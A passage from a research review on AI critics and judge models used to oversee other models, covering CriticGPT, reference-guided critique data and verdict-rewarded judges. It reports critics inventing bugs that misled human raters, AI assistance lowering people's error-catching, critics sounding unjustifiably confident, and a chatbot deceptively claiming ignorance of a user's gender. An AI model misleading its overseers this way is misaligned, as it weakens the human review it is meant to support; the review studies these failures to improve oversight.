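When the researchers trained critics only on comparisons involving code without planted bugs, the critics did far worse on both planted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that disagreement among contractors produced a poorer reward model, but the evidence for this is limited. GPT-4 replaced the human raters in this test, and the planted bugs had supplied most of the training data, so removing them may have changed the amount of data as well as its quality.

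Training on planted bugs had a drawback, because they were more severe on average and harder for people to spot than the mistakes models make naturally. During reinforcement learning, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. It still did better on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training on ordinary ChatGPT data, making fewer false complaints and missing fewer problems.

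### Trading missed bugs against invented ones

Reinforcement learning made the critic cautious, and more of the problems it reported were justified. But on natural bugs its critiques could be less comprehensive than those of the full ChatGPT, which had much more training. The researchers made up for this with Force Sampling Beam Search, a search that runs when the critic is used.

Each comment in a critique begins by quoting a piece of the code. If a program inserts the marker that opens a quotation, the model has to choose another piece of code and find something to say about it. The search begins with four critiques started in this way. The reward model picks the best two, and the critic extends each with a further forced comment in four different ways, which gives eight new critiques. After two more rounds of selecting and extending, there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8, or 28, critiques to choose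 from. The program keeps the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.5 and one with five comments scores 0.9. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.7 and 1.4, so the short critique ranks higher. With a bonus of 0.3, they are 2.1 and 2.4, so the long one ranks higher. A larger bonus therefore leads to more bugs caught but also more false complaints, and developers can change the bonus without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues usually chose a setting that produced four comments on average.

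CriticGPT's developers did not know which setting would be best for RLHF. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings for each setting and train a model on each set, which was too expensive. Running the same search on ChatGPT's critiques made them more comprehensive, but they never became as precise as CriticGPT's.

### CriticGPT compared with human reviewers

McAleese and colleagues tested the critic on planted bugs it had not seen in training, and on natural bugs that a contractor had noticed in ChatGPT's answers. Contractors who helped train ChatGPT wrote the human critiques. They reported a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review, with permission to run the code. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

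They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones in 63% of cases with natural bugs, and in more than 80% with planted bugs. CriticGPT also caught far more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. The researchers say this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews. Reviewers also sometimes didn't know a particular library, and some of the bugs were hard. Better reviewers might well have beaten the critic. The result on natural bugs is stronger evidence than the result on planted ones, because a person had already caught every natural bug in the set, which should have favoured human reviewers.

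To estimate how much critic training helped, the researchers compared critics of many sizes with ChatGPT models of the same sizes. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs, with or without critic training. If the trend for ChatGPT continued, a ChatGPT model would need about 30 times GPT-4's pretraining compute to match CriticGPT without the search. This estimate extrapolates well past the largest model they tested. It also covers only planted bugs, which CriticGPT was trained on, so the compute saved on natural errors could be much smaller.

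CriticGPT invented bugs and made trivial complaints less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people, and McAleese and colleagues describe the rate as "still quite high". OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), acknowledges that human trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after reading about problems that did not exist.

The researchers then gave contractors a review form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often reworded one or added their own. The reviews from these teams of contractors and CriticGPT were more comprehensive than those by people alone. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own reviews, but they contained fewer invented and trivial problems. The people therefore contributed mainly by removing false claims. They did this better than the search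 could, since at a given level of comprehensiveness the teams made fewer spurious complaints than CriticGPT did at any setting of the length bonus.

According to the announcement, people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". That figure is how often another contractor preferred the assisted review to the unassisted one, so it measures the quality of written reviews, not the accuracy of verdicts. It is no higher than the 63% for reviews by CriticGPT alone against those by unassisted people.

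CriticGPT was trained only on short pieces of code (the altered answers averaged about 400 tokens), and it could not read other files or run code. Trębacz and colleagues write that the CriticGPT research shaped their methods but that the critic was unsuitable for deployment. Their 2025 reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code. In their tests, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when given these abilities, and training it for code review improved it further.

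### Whether critics help people judge

Every program in CriticGPT's two main test sets contained a known bug, so these tests could not show whether critiques lead people to reject good code. In RLHF, a convincing but false complaint about the better of two answers could lead a rater to choose the worse one.

Both OpenAI teams tried to measure directly whether model-written critiques make labellers more accurate, and found little benefit. Saunders and colleagues originally asked labellers to compare summaries, and treated the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the correct answer. Critiques written by people made a single labeller significantly more accurate. Critiques written by models produced small gains that could have been due to chance. The team dropped this experiment, which needed a great deal of labelling, and counted flaws instead.

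McAleese and colleagues used problems from programming competitions, where tests establish which solutions work. Contractors saw one solution that passed and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to say which was which without running the code. Seeing critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their accuracy. The researchers suspect this was because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve problems this hard, while the critic got only one attempt at each critique. They used an early critic without the search, so a stronger one might have done better. The purpose of the research was to improve models by training them on critic-assisted ratings, but neither study tested whether this works. McAleese and colleagues assumed that it would, but warned that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

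More recent evidence shows that AI help can make people worse at catching errors. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Sampura Research led the project, with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, including Berkeley and Stanford. The questions included whether a chatbot's message was deceptive and whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict.

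The assistants were general-purpose models following instructions, not trained critics, and neither was asked to find fault with an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed up to three answers to each question, with a short argument for each. In a separate condition, Gemini 3 Flash broke the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

On the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, human accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions. On the questions it got right, human accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Sonnet was right about 65% of the time, so across all the questions the rise added about 4.8 points and the fall subtracted about 5.6, and overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. With Gemini's help, accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong similarly fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, while overall accuracy rose to 64.5%.

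People often accepted Sonnet's mistakes even when it had also suggested the right answer. In one case, a chatbot gave a user an answer about eating disorders that made sense only if the user was male. When the user asked about their gender, the chatbot replied that it had no information about it. The correct verdict is that this was deceptive, which all three unassisted people recognized. Sonnet presented arguments for both verdicts, and two of the three people who read them chose the wrong one. Across the questions about deception, when Sonnet's preferred suggestion was wrong and another was right, people who picked one of its suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time. Shi and colleagues had shuffled the suggestions and hidden Sonnet's confidence to prevent this deference.

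Different people worked with and without help, and there is no record that the researchers assigned them at random, so some of the difference in results could come from who was in each group. The effect of help varied by subject. Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26 points on factual questions designed for web search. Sonnet could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting people. The web search questions make up only 8% of the set, too few to explain the whole fall in error-catching. On questions about when to treat groups of people differently, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

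These results are consistent with the finding that critiques help people notice flaws. A suggested answer can lead people to adopt the model's mistake when it is wrong, whereas a critique gives them a particular fault to look for in an answer they already have. In the 2022 experiment, critiques helped labellers find more faults even in summaries written by the same model as the critiques.

A critic could still do similar harm by missing an error, because someone who sees no complaint about a wrong answer may check it less carefully than someone working alone. Trębacz and colleagues warn that programmers could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. OpenAI's main experiments do not isolate this effect, since they count all the flaws people found without separating out those the critic had missed. Measuring it would require showing people the critic's comments on answers whose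 errors it had missed, and comparing their verdicts with those of people who saw no comments.

The way help is presented may matter as much as its quality. Shi and colleagues cite earlier fact-checking research in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. They also suggest asking people to record a judgement before they see any advice. Either precaution would work with a critic. To apply the first, the critic could show its specific complaints and withhold its conclusion.

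## Making critique examples from known answers instead of human writers

OpenAI's critics learned from critiques that people had written or ranked, which takes a lot of paid labour. Developers can instead train a critic on critiques from a stronger model, as *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) did with GPT-4o, but no stronger model is available to teach the strongest ones. A third approach is to have a model write critiques with help that the finished critic won't have, usually a correct solution. The developers discard critiques that fail some check, then train the critic on the rest without showing it the solution. *Critic-CoT* (2024) used this method when GPT-4-Turbo needed too many attempts to criticise wrong answers to hard mathematics problems. For programming tasks, the help can be test results.

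### One problem from start to finish

*Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training* (Bao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example. The question defines f(x) = 3/(2 − x) and g(x) = 1/f⁻¹(x) + 9, where f⁻¹ is the inverse of f, and asks for g(3). The generator correctly works out that f⁻¹(x) = (2x − 3)/x. In step 3 it needs the reciprocal, x/(2x − 3), but writes x²/(2x − 3), so it gets 9/3 + 9 = 12 instead of 3/3 + 9 = 10.

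This mistake becomes a training example in four steps:

1. A model reads the question, the wrong solution and a correct one. It compares them and writes a critique, which explains that step 3 multiplies by x twice instead of once and that the answer should be 10.
2. A program checks that the critique ends in the right verdict, "incorrect". A stricter check has a model revise the solution using the critique, and keeps the critique only if the revision reaches 10.
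3. The developers remove the correct solution. The input is now just the question and the wrong solution, and the target output is the critique.
4. The critic trains on this pair by supervised fine-tuning.

Ideally, the critic learns to redo the algebra itself, which is feasible here. But the critique that Bao and colleagues print describes an early step as "correct in both solutions". They present it as an example of successful self-critique, where the model sees only its own solution, whereas their prompt for writing training critiques supplies two. If the trained critic wrote this critique, it had learned to refer to a second solution even when given only one.

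### Comparing solutions and checking the revision

*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SCRIT, a system that uses this approach. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, wrote and filtered the critiques, then trained on them. Without a reference solution, it tended to approve wrong steps without really checking them.

The researchers began with 452,000 mathematics problems and had seven other models each write one solution to every problem. They kept problems with at least one correct and one incorrect solution, so that a correct one could serve as the reference. Qwen first analysed the reference for key concepts and likely pitfalls. It then went through the other solution until it found an error. It gave a verdict and completed the solution correctly from that point. It also compared pairs of correct solutions, so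 that the critic would learn when to approve a solution.

Some of these critiques found no mistake in any step but rejected the final answer because it differed from the reference. To remove them, the researchers had Qwen check each revised solution without the reference, and kept the critique only if Qwen found no errors. This check is weaker than comparing the revision with the known answer, because Qwen tends to approve wrong steps when it has no reference. About half of the 665,000 critiques passed, and 170,000 remained after the researchers balanced right and wrong solutions.

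The table compares o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, with the model before and after training. The first three rows give the percentage of problems answered correctly after critique and revision. The last row gives the harmonic mean of the success rates on right and wrong solutions. A wrong solution counts as a success only if the critic both corrects it and places the first error within one step of where people placed it.

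| Test | Before | After | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions only | 39.7 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Balanced mix of right and wrong solutions | 57.7 | 62.1 | 65.7 |
| Qwen's own solutions | 61.7 | 62.9 | 65.8 |
| Finding and correcting the first error | 37.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |

A critic can do well in the first three rows by ignoring the solution and solving the problem itself, so the last row is better evidence that the critic learned to find mistakes. Using a reference to write the training critiques also improved accuracy. Averaged over the first three tests, accuracy was 53.0% before training, 55.1% after training on critiques written without a reference, and 58.3% after training on critiques written with one.

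Some of the reference answers were wrong, which can teach a critic to reject correct solutions. A specialised mathematics model had produced the answers and a reward model had selected them. When people checked 100, about 85% were correct.

### Keeping critiques that reach the right verdict

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, used much smaller models. They trained a generator on 45,000 mathematics problems with reinforcement learning and saved the solutions it wrote during training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then critiqued these solutions. It was shown the correct solution to each problem but told not to mention a "ground truth" or "official solution". A program kept only the critiques whose verdicts were right. This produced 170,000 examples for a critic based on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 116,000 for one based on the 7B version.

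A correct verdict is weak evidence of a good critique when the writer has already seen the answer. In two sets of critiques checked by hand, only 80% and 77% had correct content. Even the critique that Yang and colleagues print as an illustration contains an error. The problem asks for the fewest games among 16 teams such that any three teams include two that have played each other. The critique correctly rejects 65 and gives 56, but its first step reverses the condition, ruling out three teams that have all played one another instead of three teams with no games among them.

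To test the critics, the researchers sampled 16 solutions to each problem and 16 critiques of each solution. They then took a weighted vote among the solutions' answers, giving a solution more weight if more of its critiques were favorable.

| Method of choosing an answer | 1.5B generator | 7B generator |
|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 55.7% | 61.8% |
| Critic trained only to imitate the critiques | 55.5% | 62.2% |
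| Same critic after reinforcement learning on verdicts | 58.2% | 63.0% |

Imitating the critiques therefore added almost nothing to a plain vote. Yang and colleagues still consider it necessary before reinforcement learning, because the base models often just repeated their instructions or the solution, leaving few real critiques to learn from. Reinforcement learning also needed equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, because when about 75% were wrong, the critic learned to reject nearly every solution.

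### Choosing critiques by human preference

Many questions have no single right answer, but people can still say which of two answers they prefer. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) based their method, Critic-RM, on such preferences. Their data came from public collections covering chat, reasoning and safety, plus model-written pairs for mathematics and safety.

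Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes ten critiques of each answer in a pair, each with a score from 1 to 10, without being shown which answer people preferred. The human preferences are used only for filtering, and a pair stays in the training set if the preferred answer has the higher average score. The model then rates its own critiques and keeps the best two for each answer.

The trained model, Critic-RM, writes a critique and then scores the answer. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, it chose correctly 90.5% of the time, against 86.4% for a scalar reward model trained on the same preferences. The largest gain was on safety questions, from 83.8% to 94.1%, while accuracy on ordinary chat was slightly lower. Critic-RM also relied less on formatting. In the mathematics questions, better and worse answers mostly marked their final results differently. When Yu and colleagues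 removed this clue, accuracy fell by 3.4 points for the scalar model and 0.4 for Critic-RM.

A critique can favour the answer people prefer but give poor reasons for it. In one published example, Critic-RM criticises the rejected answer for giving a "hypothetical or fictional account" of a project manager's experience, but the preferred answer is also an invented story about a project manager.

Filtering also removes many of the hardest cases. Critic-RM discards every pair on which the model's average scores contradict the human preference. SCRIT kept 92% of critiques on grade-school problems but only 27% on olympiad problems. Both critics therefore have the least training data for the cases where they are weakest, although Critic-RM did worse when Yu and colleagues trained it on all the data.

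### When the training errors are not the real errors

Like CriticGPT, a critic trained on planted errors may miss other kinds of error. Tang and colleagues also had Qwen plant mistakes in correct solutions and then criticise them. The mistakes were mostly simple arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables. Training on the full set of these critiques lowered accuracy from the untrained model's 53.0% to 49.0%.

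Real errors can go out of date as the generator improves. Bao and colleagues trained a model in three rounds, each time collecting its current mistakes, having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct criticise them with access to a reference, and retraining the model on the critiques. They then had the model from each round criticise solutions from every round. The table gives critique accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent.

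| | Round 1 solutions | Round 2 solutions | Round 3 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 critic | 25.1 | 24.8 | 19.6 |
| Round 2 critic | 31.5 | 26.2 | 19.3 |
| Round 3 critic | 30.6 | 32.5 | 24.8 |

The critics from rounds 2 and 3 did best on solutions from the round before their own. Bao and colleagues conclude that the critics had adapted to mistakes the generator no longer made. However, all three critics did worst on round 3 solutions, perhaps because the remaining mistakes were harder to find. Difficulty alone would not explain why the round 3 critic did better on round 2 solutions than on round 1 solutions, but that difference is only 1.9 points. Tang and colleagues also found that training on solutions from any one of the seven generators, instead of all seven, lowered accuracy by less than a point.

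Bao and colleagues' remedy is on-policy training, in which the model learns from solutions it writes during training, so the solutions it critiques change as the model does. They first train it on 60,000 critiques made with hidden references. During reinforcement learning, the model then writes a solution to each problem, four critiques of that solution and eight revisions for each critique. Solutions and revisions earn a reward if their answer is right. A critique's reward is the share of its revisions that are right, so 0.75 if six of the eight succeed, with a penalty of 1 if the critique misjudges whether the solution is right.

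This brought Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four mathematics tests to 78.4%, compared with 74.8% for three rounds of the *Critic-CoT* method. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, the figures were 68.8% and 63.4%. With Qwen, the new method corrected 41% of wrong answers and made 9% of right ones wrong, compared with 26% and 7% for *Critic-CoT*.

When the researchers set the solutions in advance, accuracy rose and then fell, but with fresh solutions it kept rising until it levelled off. The comparison does not isolate the effect of outdated errors, because setting the solutions in advance also stopped the model from practising solving the problems.

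### Tasks without a reference answer

On-policy training still needs known answers to calculate the rewards. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models a judge with no reference as solving the question again and comparing results, so its verdict depends on its own ability to solve the question. That account does not cover cases where a quick check of units or a single step exposes the mistake. On an unsolved problem, the model writing the training critiques has no known answer to work from, just like the critic it is meant to teach. On an essay question, a reference is only one of many good answers, so differing from it is not in itself a mistake.

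Grading criteria, or rubrics, can replace a reference answer. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) trains a model to write criteria from the question alone, guided by a copy of the model that is also given a reference answer. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) guides a judge with a high-quality rubric during training, and afterward the judge has to write its own. People may still have to write the rubrics, since the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reports that a handwritten rubric works far better than a model-written one in this kind of training.

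Another substitute is a judge model. One method tested in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) gives a critique 1 if the judge rates the revision better than the original, 0.5 if it rates them about equal and 0 if it rates the revision worse. The critic also learns the judge's mistakes, because it is trained on these scores.

### Confidence that comes from the hidden answer

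A model that has seen the correct answer can point out an error with confidence. Fine-tuning on its critiques teaches the critic to sound equally confident without the answer, whether or not it could have found the error itself. On problems beyond its ability, the critic may learn only to name a faulty step and sound sure. Yang and colleagues forbade any mention of the reference answer, which hides the source of this confidence but doesn't make the error easier to find.

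Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured a similar effect in problem solving. When a 7B reasoning model could see a full solution, its use of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" fell from 182.5 to 8.8 per response. The researchers then trained the model on 800 correct responses written with the solution visible. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 55% to 20%, compared with 51% after training on correct responses written without the solution. The responses written with the solution visible were also about one-seventh as long, so the model may have lost accuracy because they lacked reasoning as well as expressions of doubt. It is still an inference that the same happens to critics.

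Seeing the correct solution does not guarantee that a model finds the error, either. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, gave three Qwen3 models partial solutions that already contained a mistake. When the models were also shown a correct solution, they recovered and finished correctly 75% to 89% of the time, compared with 49% to 66% without it. But when asked whether the partial solution was correct so far, they noticed the mistake only 13% to 25.5% of the time with the correct solution, and the two larger models did worse than they had without it. Unreadable responses counted as failures, which lowered the scores somewhat. A partial solution has no final answer to compare with the reference, so models that criticise complete solutions may often be noticing that the answers differ, then looking for a step that could explain the difference.

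*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) found a related limit when a model rated a faulty solution token by token. The model's ratings did not change at the error when it had a reference, but when it had a written critique, they changed where the critique placed the error. A critique can therefore add information that the reference does not provide, but only if its writer has correctly located the error.

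Sampling several critiques can reveal uncertainty that a single critique doesn't show. Yang and colleagues' system declines to answer when, on average, fewer than 20% of the critiques approve the solutions that reach its chosen answer. They score a right answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and a refusal as 0. With the 1.5B models, the system's average score was 0.33, compared with 0.16 if it had always answered. Sampling critiques this way works only if they disagree, because a critic that repeats the same unfounded complaint will still look certain.

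## Rewarding a critic for the right verdict

Example critiques have to be generated and filtered, even when a model writes them. A simpler approach does without them. The critic writes any reasoning followed by a verdict, and training rewards it when the verdict is right. Critics trained this way serve mainly as judges, so the main alternative to them is the scalar reward model, which learns from the same labels but outputs only a score.

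### From one number to written reasoning

To build a scalar reward model, developers take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with a small network that outputs one number. They train it on pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the better one. The usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability:

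P(A is better than B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

loss = −log P(the preferred answer is better)

If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the loss by raising the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it, and a score of 2 can't be interpreted without another score to compare it with.

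Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, point out that such a model has to do all its reasoning in a single pass, without intermediate steps. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, give an example of an error that such a model can miss. In a maths word problem, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix at $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with 20% off for taking both. One solution counts $8 for the pair instead of $16, so it gets a saving of $42 instead of $34. A model trained to output the probability that a solution is right gave this one 0.999.

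The generative verifier first writes a check of each step, then answers the question "Is the answer correct?" Its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes" given that check. It repeats this 32 times and averages the probabilities. For Tim's problem, it calculated that the pair should cost $16 and gave the answer a score of 0.0015.

When a verifier based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions, the share of grade-school problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. Much of the benefit comes from using any verifier. On college mathematics questions, accuracy was 47.6% without selection, 53.0% with the number-only verifier and 56.1% with the generative one. A version of the generative verifier that answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning first did about as well as the number-only verifier or slightly better, so most of the generative verifier's advantage over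 the number-only one comes from the written reasoning.

Critique-out-Loud models keep the scalar output but write a critique before producing it. Ankner and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3 models on critiques by the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The models then wrote their own critiques of the same answers, and the researchers used these to train the scoring network with the Bradley-Terry loss. On RewardBench, the 8B model was 4.65 points more accurate than ordinary scalar models, and the 70B model was 5.84 points more accurate.

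Without the second step, when the scoring network trained on the larger model's critiques instead, accuracy for the 8B model was 5.60 points lower, a loss greater than the gain from writing critiques. The network had learned to rely on better critiques than it would receive in use.

### The training recipe

Both of these methods still need written critiques to start from. Reinforcement learning can work from verdicts alone:

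1. The developers collect questions, each with two answers and a label for the better one.
2. The judge reads a question and both answers, then writes several critiques, each ending in a verdict in a fixed format.
3. A program finds the verdict in each critique.
4. A critique earns 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
5. GRPO updates the judge from these rewards.

The reward ignores the reasoning itself, so a right verdict with wrong reasons earns as much as one with good reasons.

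Some developers give −1 instead of 0 for a wrong verdict. Under the GRPO formula given earlier, this makes no difference, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives the same advantages either way. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found differences of up to six points on individual benchmarks when they added a negative reward, with the largest on a test of only 205 pairs. If they used the formula unchanged, those differences come from chance variation between runs, which is a reason to distrust small gaps between judges generally.

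### Four judges trained on verdicts

Rewarding a critic for the right verdict first requires labels that show which verdict is right. J1, from Meta, uses 22,000 pairs of answers that models made without human raters. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer is one with a wrong result. For 17,000 open-ended requests, a model alters the request and answers the altered version, so the worse answer is fluent but addresses a slightly different question. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore trained a model on 100,000 examples scored by GPT-4. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used public collections of preferences along with pairs of answers to programming and mathematics problems. DeepSeek-GRM, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2025, used far more data than the others, with about 1.27 million examples for fine-tuning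 and 237,000 for reinforcement learning.

J1 and RM-R1 reward only the choice between the two answers. JudgeLRM scores each answer from 1 to 10 and earns a more detailed reward. It earns 1 point for correct formatting and 2 for putting the answers in the right order, but loses 1.5 for the wrong order. It also earns 1 point for matching GPT-4's scores exactly, or 0.6 for coming within two points in total, and another 0.2 if the gap between its scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's. If GPT-4 gave 8 and 5, a judge that gives 7 and 5 earns 3.6 (1 + 2 + 0.6), while one that gives 5 and 6 gets −0.5 (1 − 1.5). Without the rewards for closeness and a wide gap, JudgeLRM's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) against human labels fell from 75.1 to 70.4.

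Developers disagree about whether a judge should learn to imitate critiques before it is rewarded for correct verdicts. JudgeLRM was trained without that step, and it beat the same starting model fine-tuned on GPT-4's judgements by 7 points on human labels, but by less than 2 points on GPT-4's labels. Chen, Hu and colleagues argue that imitation helps least where judging takes the most reasoning. Their evidence is a trend across five categories of question, based on a model's ratings of how much reasoning each comparison needed. In a published example, that model accepts x = 2 as a solution of x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0, although the left side then equals −20.

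Chen, Li and colleagues found that ordinary chat models did not reach their full ability through reinforcement learning alone, so they first trained their model, RM-R1, to imitate about 8,700 judgements by stronger models such as OpenAI's o3. RM-R1 begins by classifying each question as reasoning or chat. It solves reasoning questions itself before comparing the answers, and for chat questions it writes a weighted list of criteria to judge the answers by.

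Results on the PPE benchmark show where this training helps. One half of PPE contains people's preferences between chatbots' answers, and the other contains questions with known answers. Whitehouse and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent, some taken from DeepSeek's paper.

| Judge | People's preferences | Known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B before training | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| J1-70B, trained from it | 66.3 | 72.9 |
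| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | 64.7 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek's scalar model, 27B | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model | 68.0 | 76.5 |

Training added 7 points on questions with known answers but almost nothing on preferences. The labels may explain this, since an answer to a slightly different question is worse for reasons that have little to do with taste. However, the smaller J1-8B gained about 4 points on each half. DeepSeek's scalar model beat DeepSeek-GRM on both halves.

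Results are hard to compare across papers because each team tests under its own conditions. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests several judges on the same five benchmarks. The table shows results for three of the benchmarks and the average of all five. RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects small differences in content and is not swayed by differences in style.

| Judge | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | Average of five |
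|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-8B (scalar) | 93.9 | 79.7 | 72.4 | 76.5 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 79.0 | 55.6 | 78.5 | 68.8 |
| RM-R1-7B | 82.3 | 61.4 | 75.1 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | 76.8 | 56.0 | 63.5 | 65.2 |
| Mix-GRM-8B (their own) | 91.8 | 77.5 | 82.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.3 | 91.1 | 93.8 | 87.2 |

The scalar model beat all three of the 2025 judges on average, although JudgeLRM and RM-R1 did better on RM-Bench, so written reasoning doesn't guarantee a better judge. The judges also start from different models (Mix-GRM uses the newer Qwen3, for example), so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference is due to the training method. Size matters too. The largest RM-R1, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5 on three benchmarks in its developers' tests, against 78.8 for the best scalar model. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, scored well above every specialised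 judge in the table, so the small judges are attractive mainly where cost matters or developers need to run their own model.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Critiques often get longer during this kind of training, but rewarding length directly can make judgement worse. When Chen, Hu and colleagues gave JudgeLRM a bonus of 0.2 for reasoning longer than 120 tokens, its F1 score fell from 75.1 to 71.3.

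*Beyond Length Scaling* distinguishes broad critiques, which consider many criteria, from deep ones, which check one thing thoroughly. The researchers made broad critiques by having a model write several independently and merging their criteria. They made deep ones by having the model solve the problem first and then judge the answers against its solution. They trained one judge on broad critiques, another on deep critiques, and a third, Mix-GRM, on broad critiques of preference questions and deep critiques of questions with right answers. They then trained all the judges with reinforcement learning on verdicts. The table gives their final accuracy in percent.

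| Critiques in training | Preference questions | Questions with right answers | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.9 | 76.4 | not reported |
| Broad | 71.0 | 71.5 | 824 |
| Deep | 71.0 | 77.7 | 702 |
| Mixed | 72.6 | 78.7 | 731 |

The broad critiques were the longest but did worst on questions that have a right answer. In one example, two answers predict which chemical reaction will occur. The broad critique favored the answer that discussed every option, even though that answer wrongly predicted that magnesium would displace the more reactive potassium. The deep critique identified the right reaction and chose the other answer. But on a question in Japanese about Afghanistan and Pakistan, the deep critique focused on historical content and wrongly chose an answer in English, while the broad critique pointed out that the answer was in the wrong language.

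Reinforcement learning also taught Mix-GRM when to use each kind of critique. The form of the critique suited the type of question 73% of the time before this training and 95% afterwards, although the reward depended only on the verdict.

A judge can run a program for exact calculations instead of working through them in text. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains judges to write code during a critique, run it and use the result. These judges beat text-only reasoning judges by up to 7.7% when choosing between two answers.

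### Voting over several verdicts

A judge that writes its reasoning can produce a different critique each time, so developers can take a majority vote. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time and each verdict is independent of the others. A majority of five is right if three, four or all five verdicts are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

If each verdict has a 70% chance of being right and the verdicts are independent, a majority vote of five is right 84% of the time. But verdicts from one model are not independent, because the model may misread the same question the same way every time. Suppose it always gets 20% of questions wrong and is right 87.5% of the time on the rest, which still averages 70%. A vote of five then reaches only 79%, and no number of votes can get past 80%. Voting also lowers accuracy on questions where the judge is wrong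 more often than right. If each verdict has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five has only a 32% chance.

The measured gains from voting suggest that most errors are shared, meaning that a model's verdicts tend to be wrong on the same questions. J1-70B scored 69.6% on PPE with one verdict and 70.4% with a vote of 32. If those 32 verdicts were independent and each had the same 69.6% accuracy, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. Some of the remaining errors may be cases where one person's preference was unusual, which voting could not predict. DeepSeek-GRM gained more, from 62.2% to 65.2%, but it used a second reward model to guide the vote.

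Averaging over as many as 16 critiques helped Critique-out-Loud models only on reasoning questions, and by at most 0.7 points. On those questions, accuracy improved steadily only for answers of one or two sentences. For longer answers, it began to fall after eight critiques. Voting also takes a lot of computation. J1's critiques are about 500 tokens each, so 32 of them take about 16,000 tokens per comparison, while a scalar model generates none.

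Agreement between samples can also serve as a training reward. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains judges on their own consistency without human feedback, which improved Qwen3-14B by 1.3 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 1.6. This method can't correct an error that all the samples share.

### Position, length and style

Many judges favour an answer because of where it appears. Testing each pair in only one order hides this bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer is still right half the time. Whitehouse and colleagues showed judges each pair in both orders and counted a success only if both verdicts were right. Under this rule, a judge that always picks the first answer scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25%. The results below are percentages for the PPE questions with known answers.

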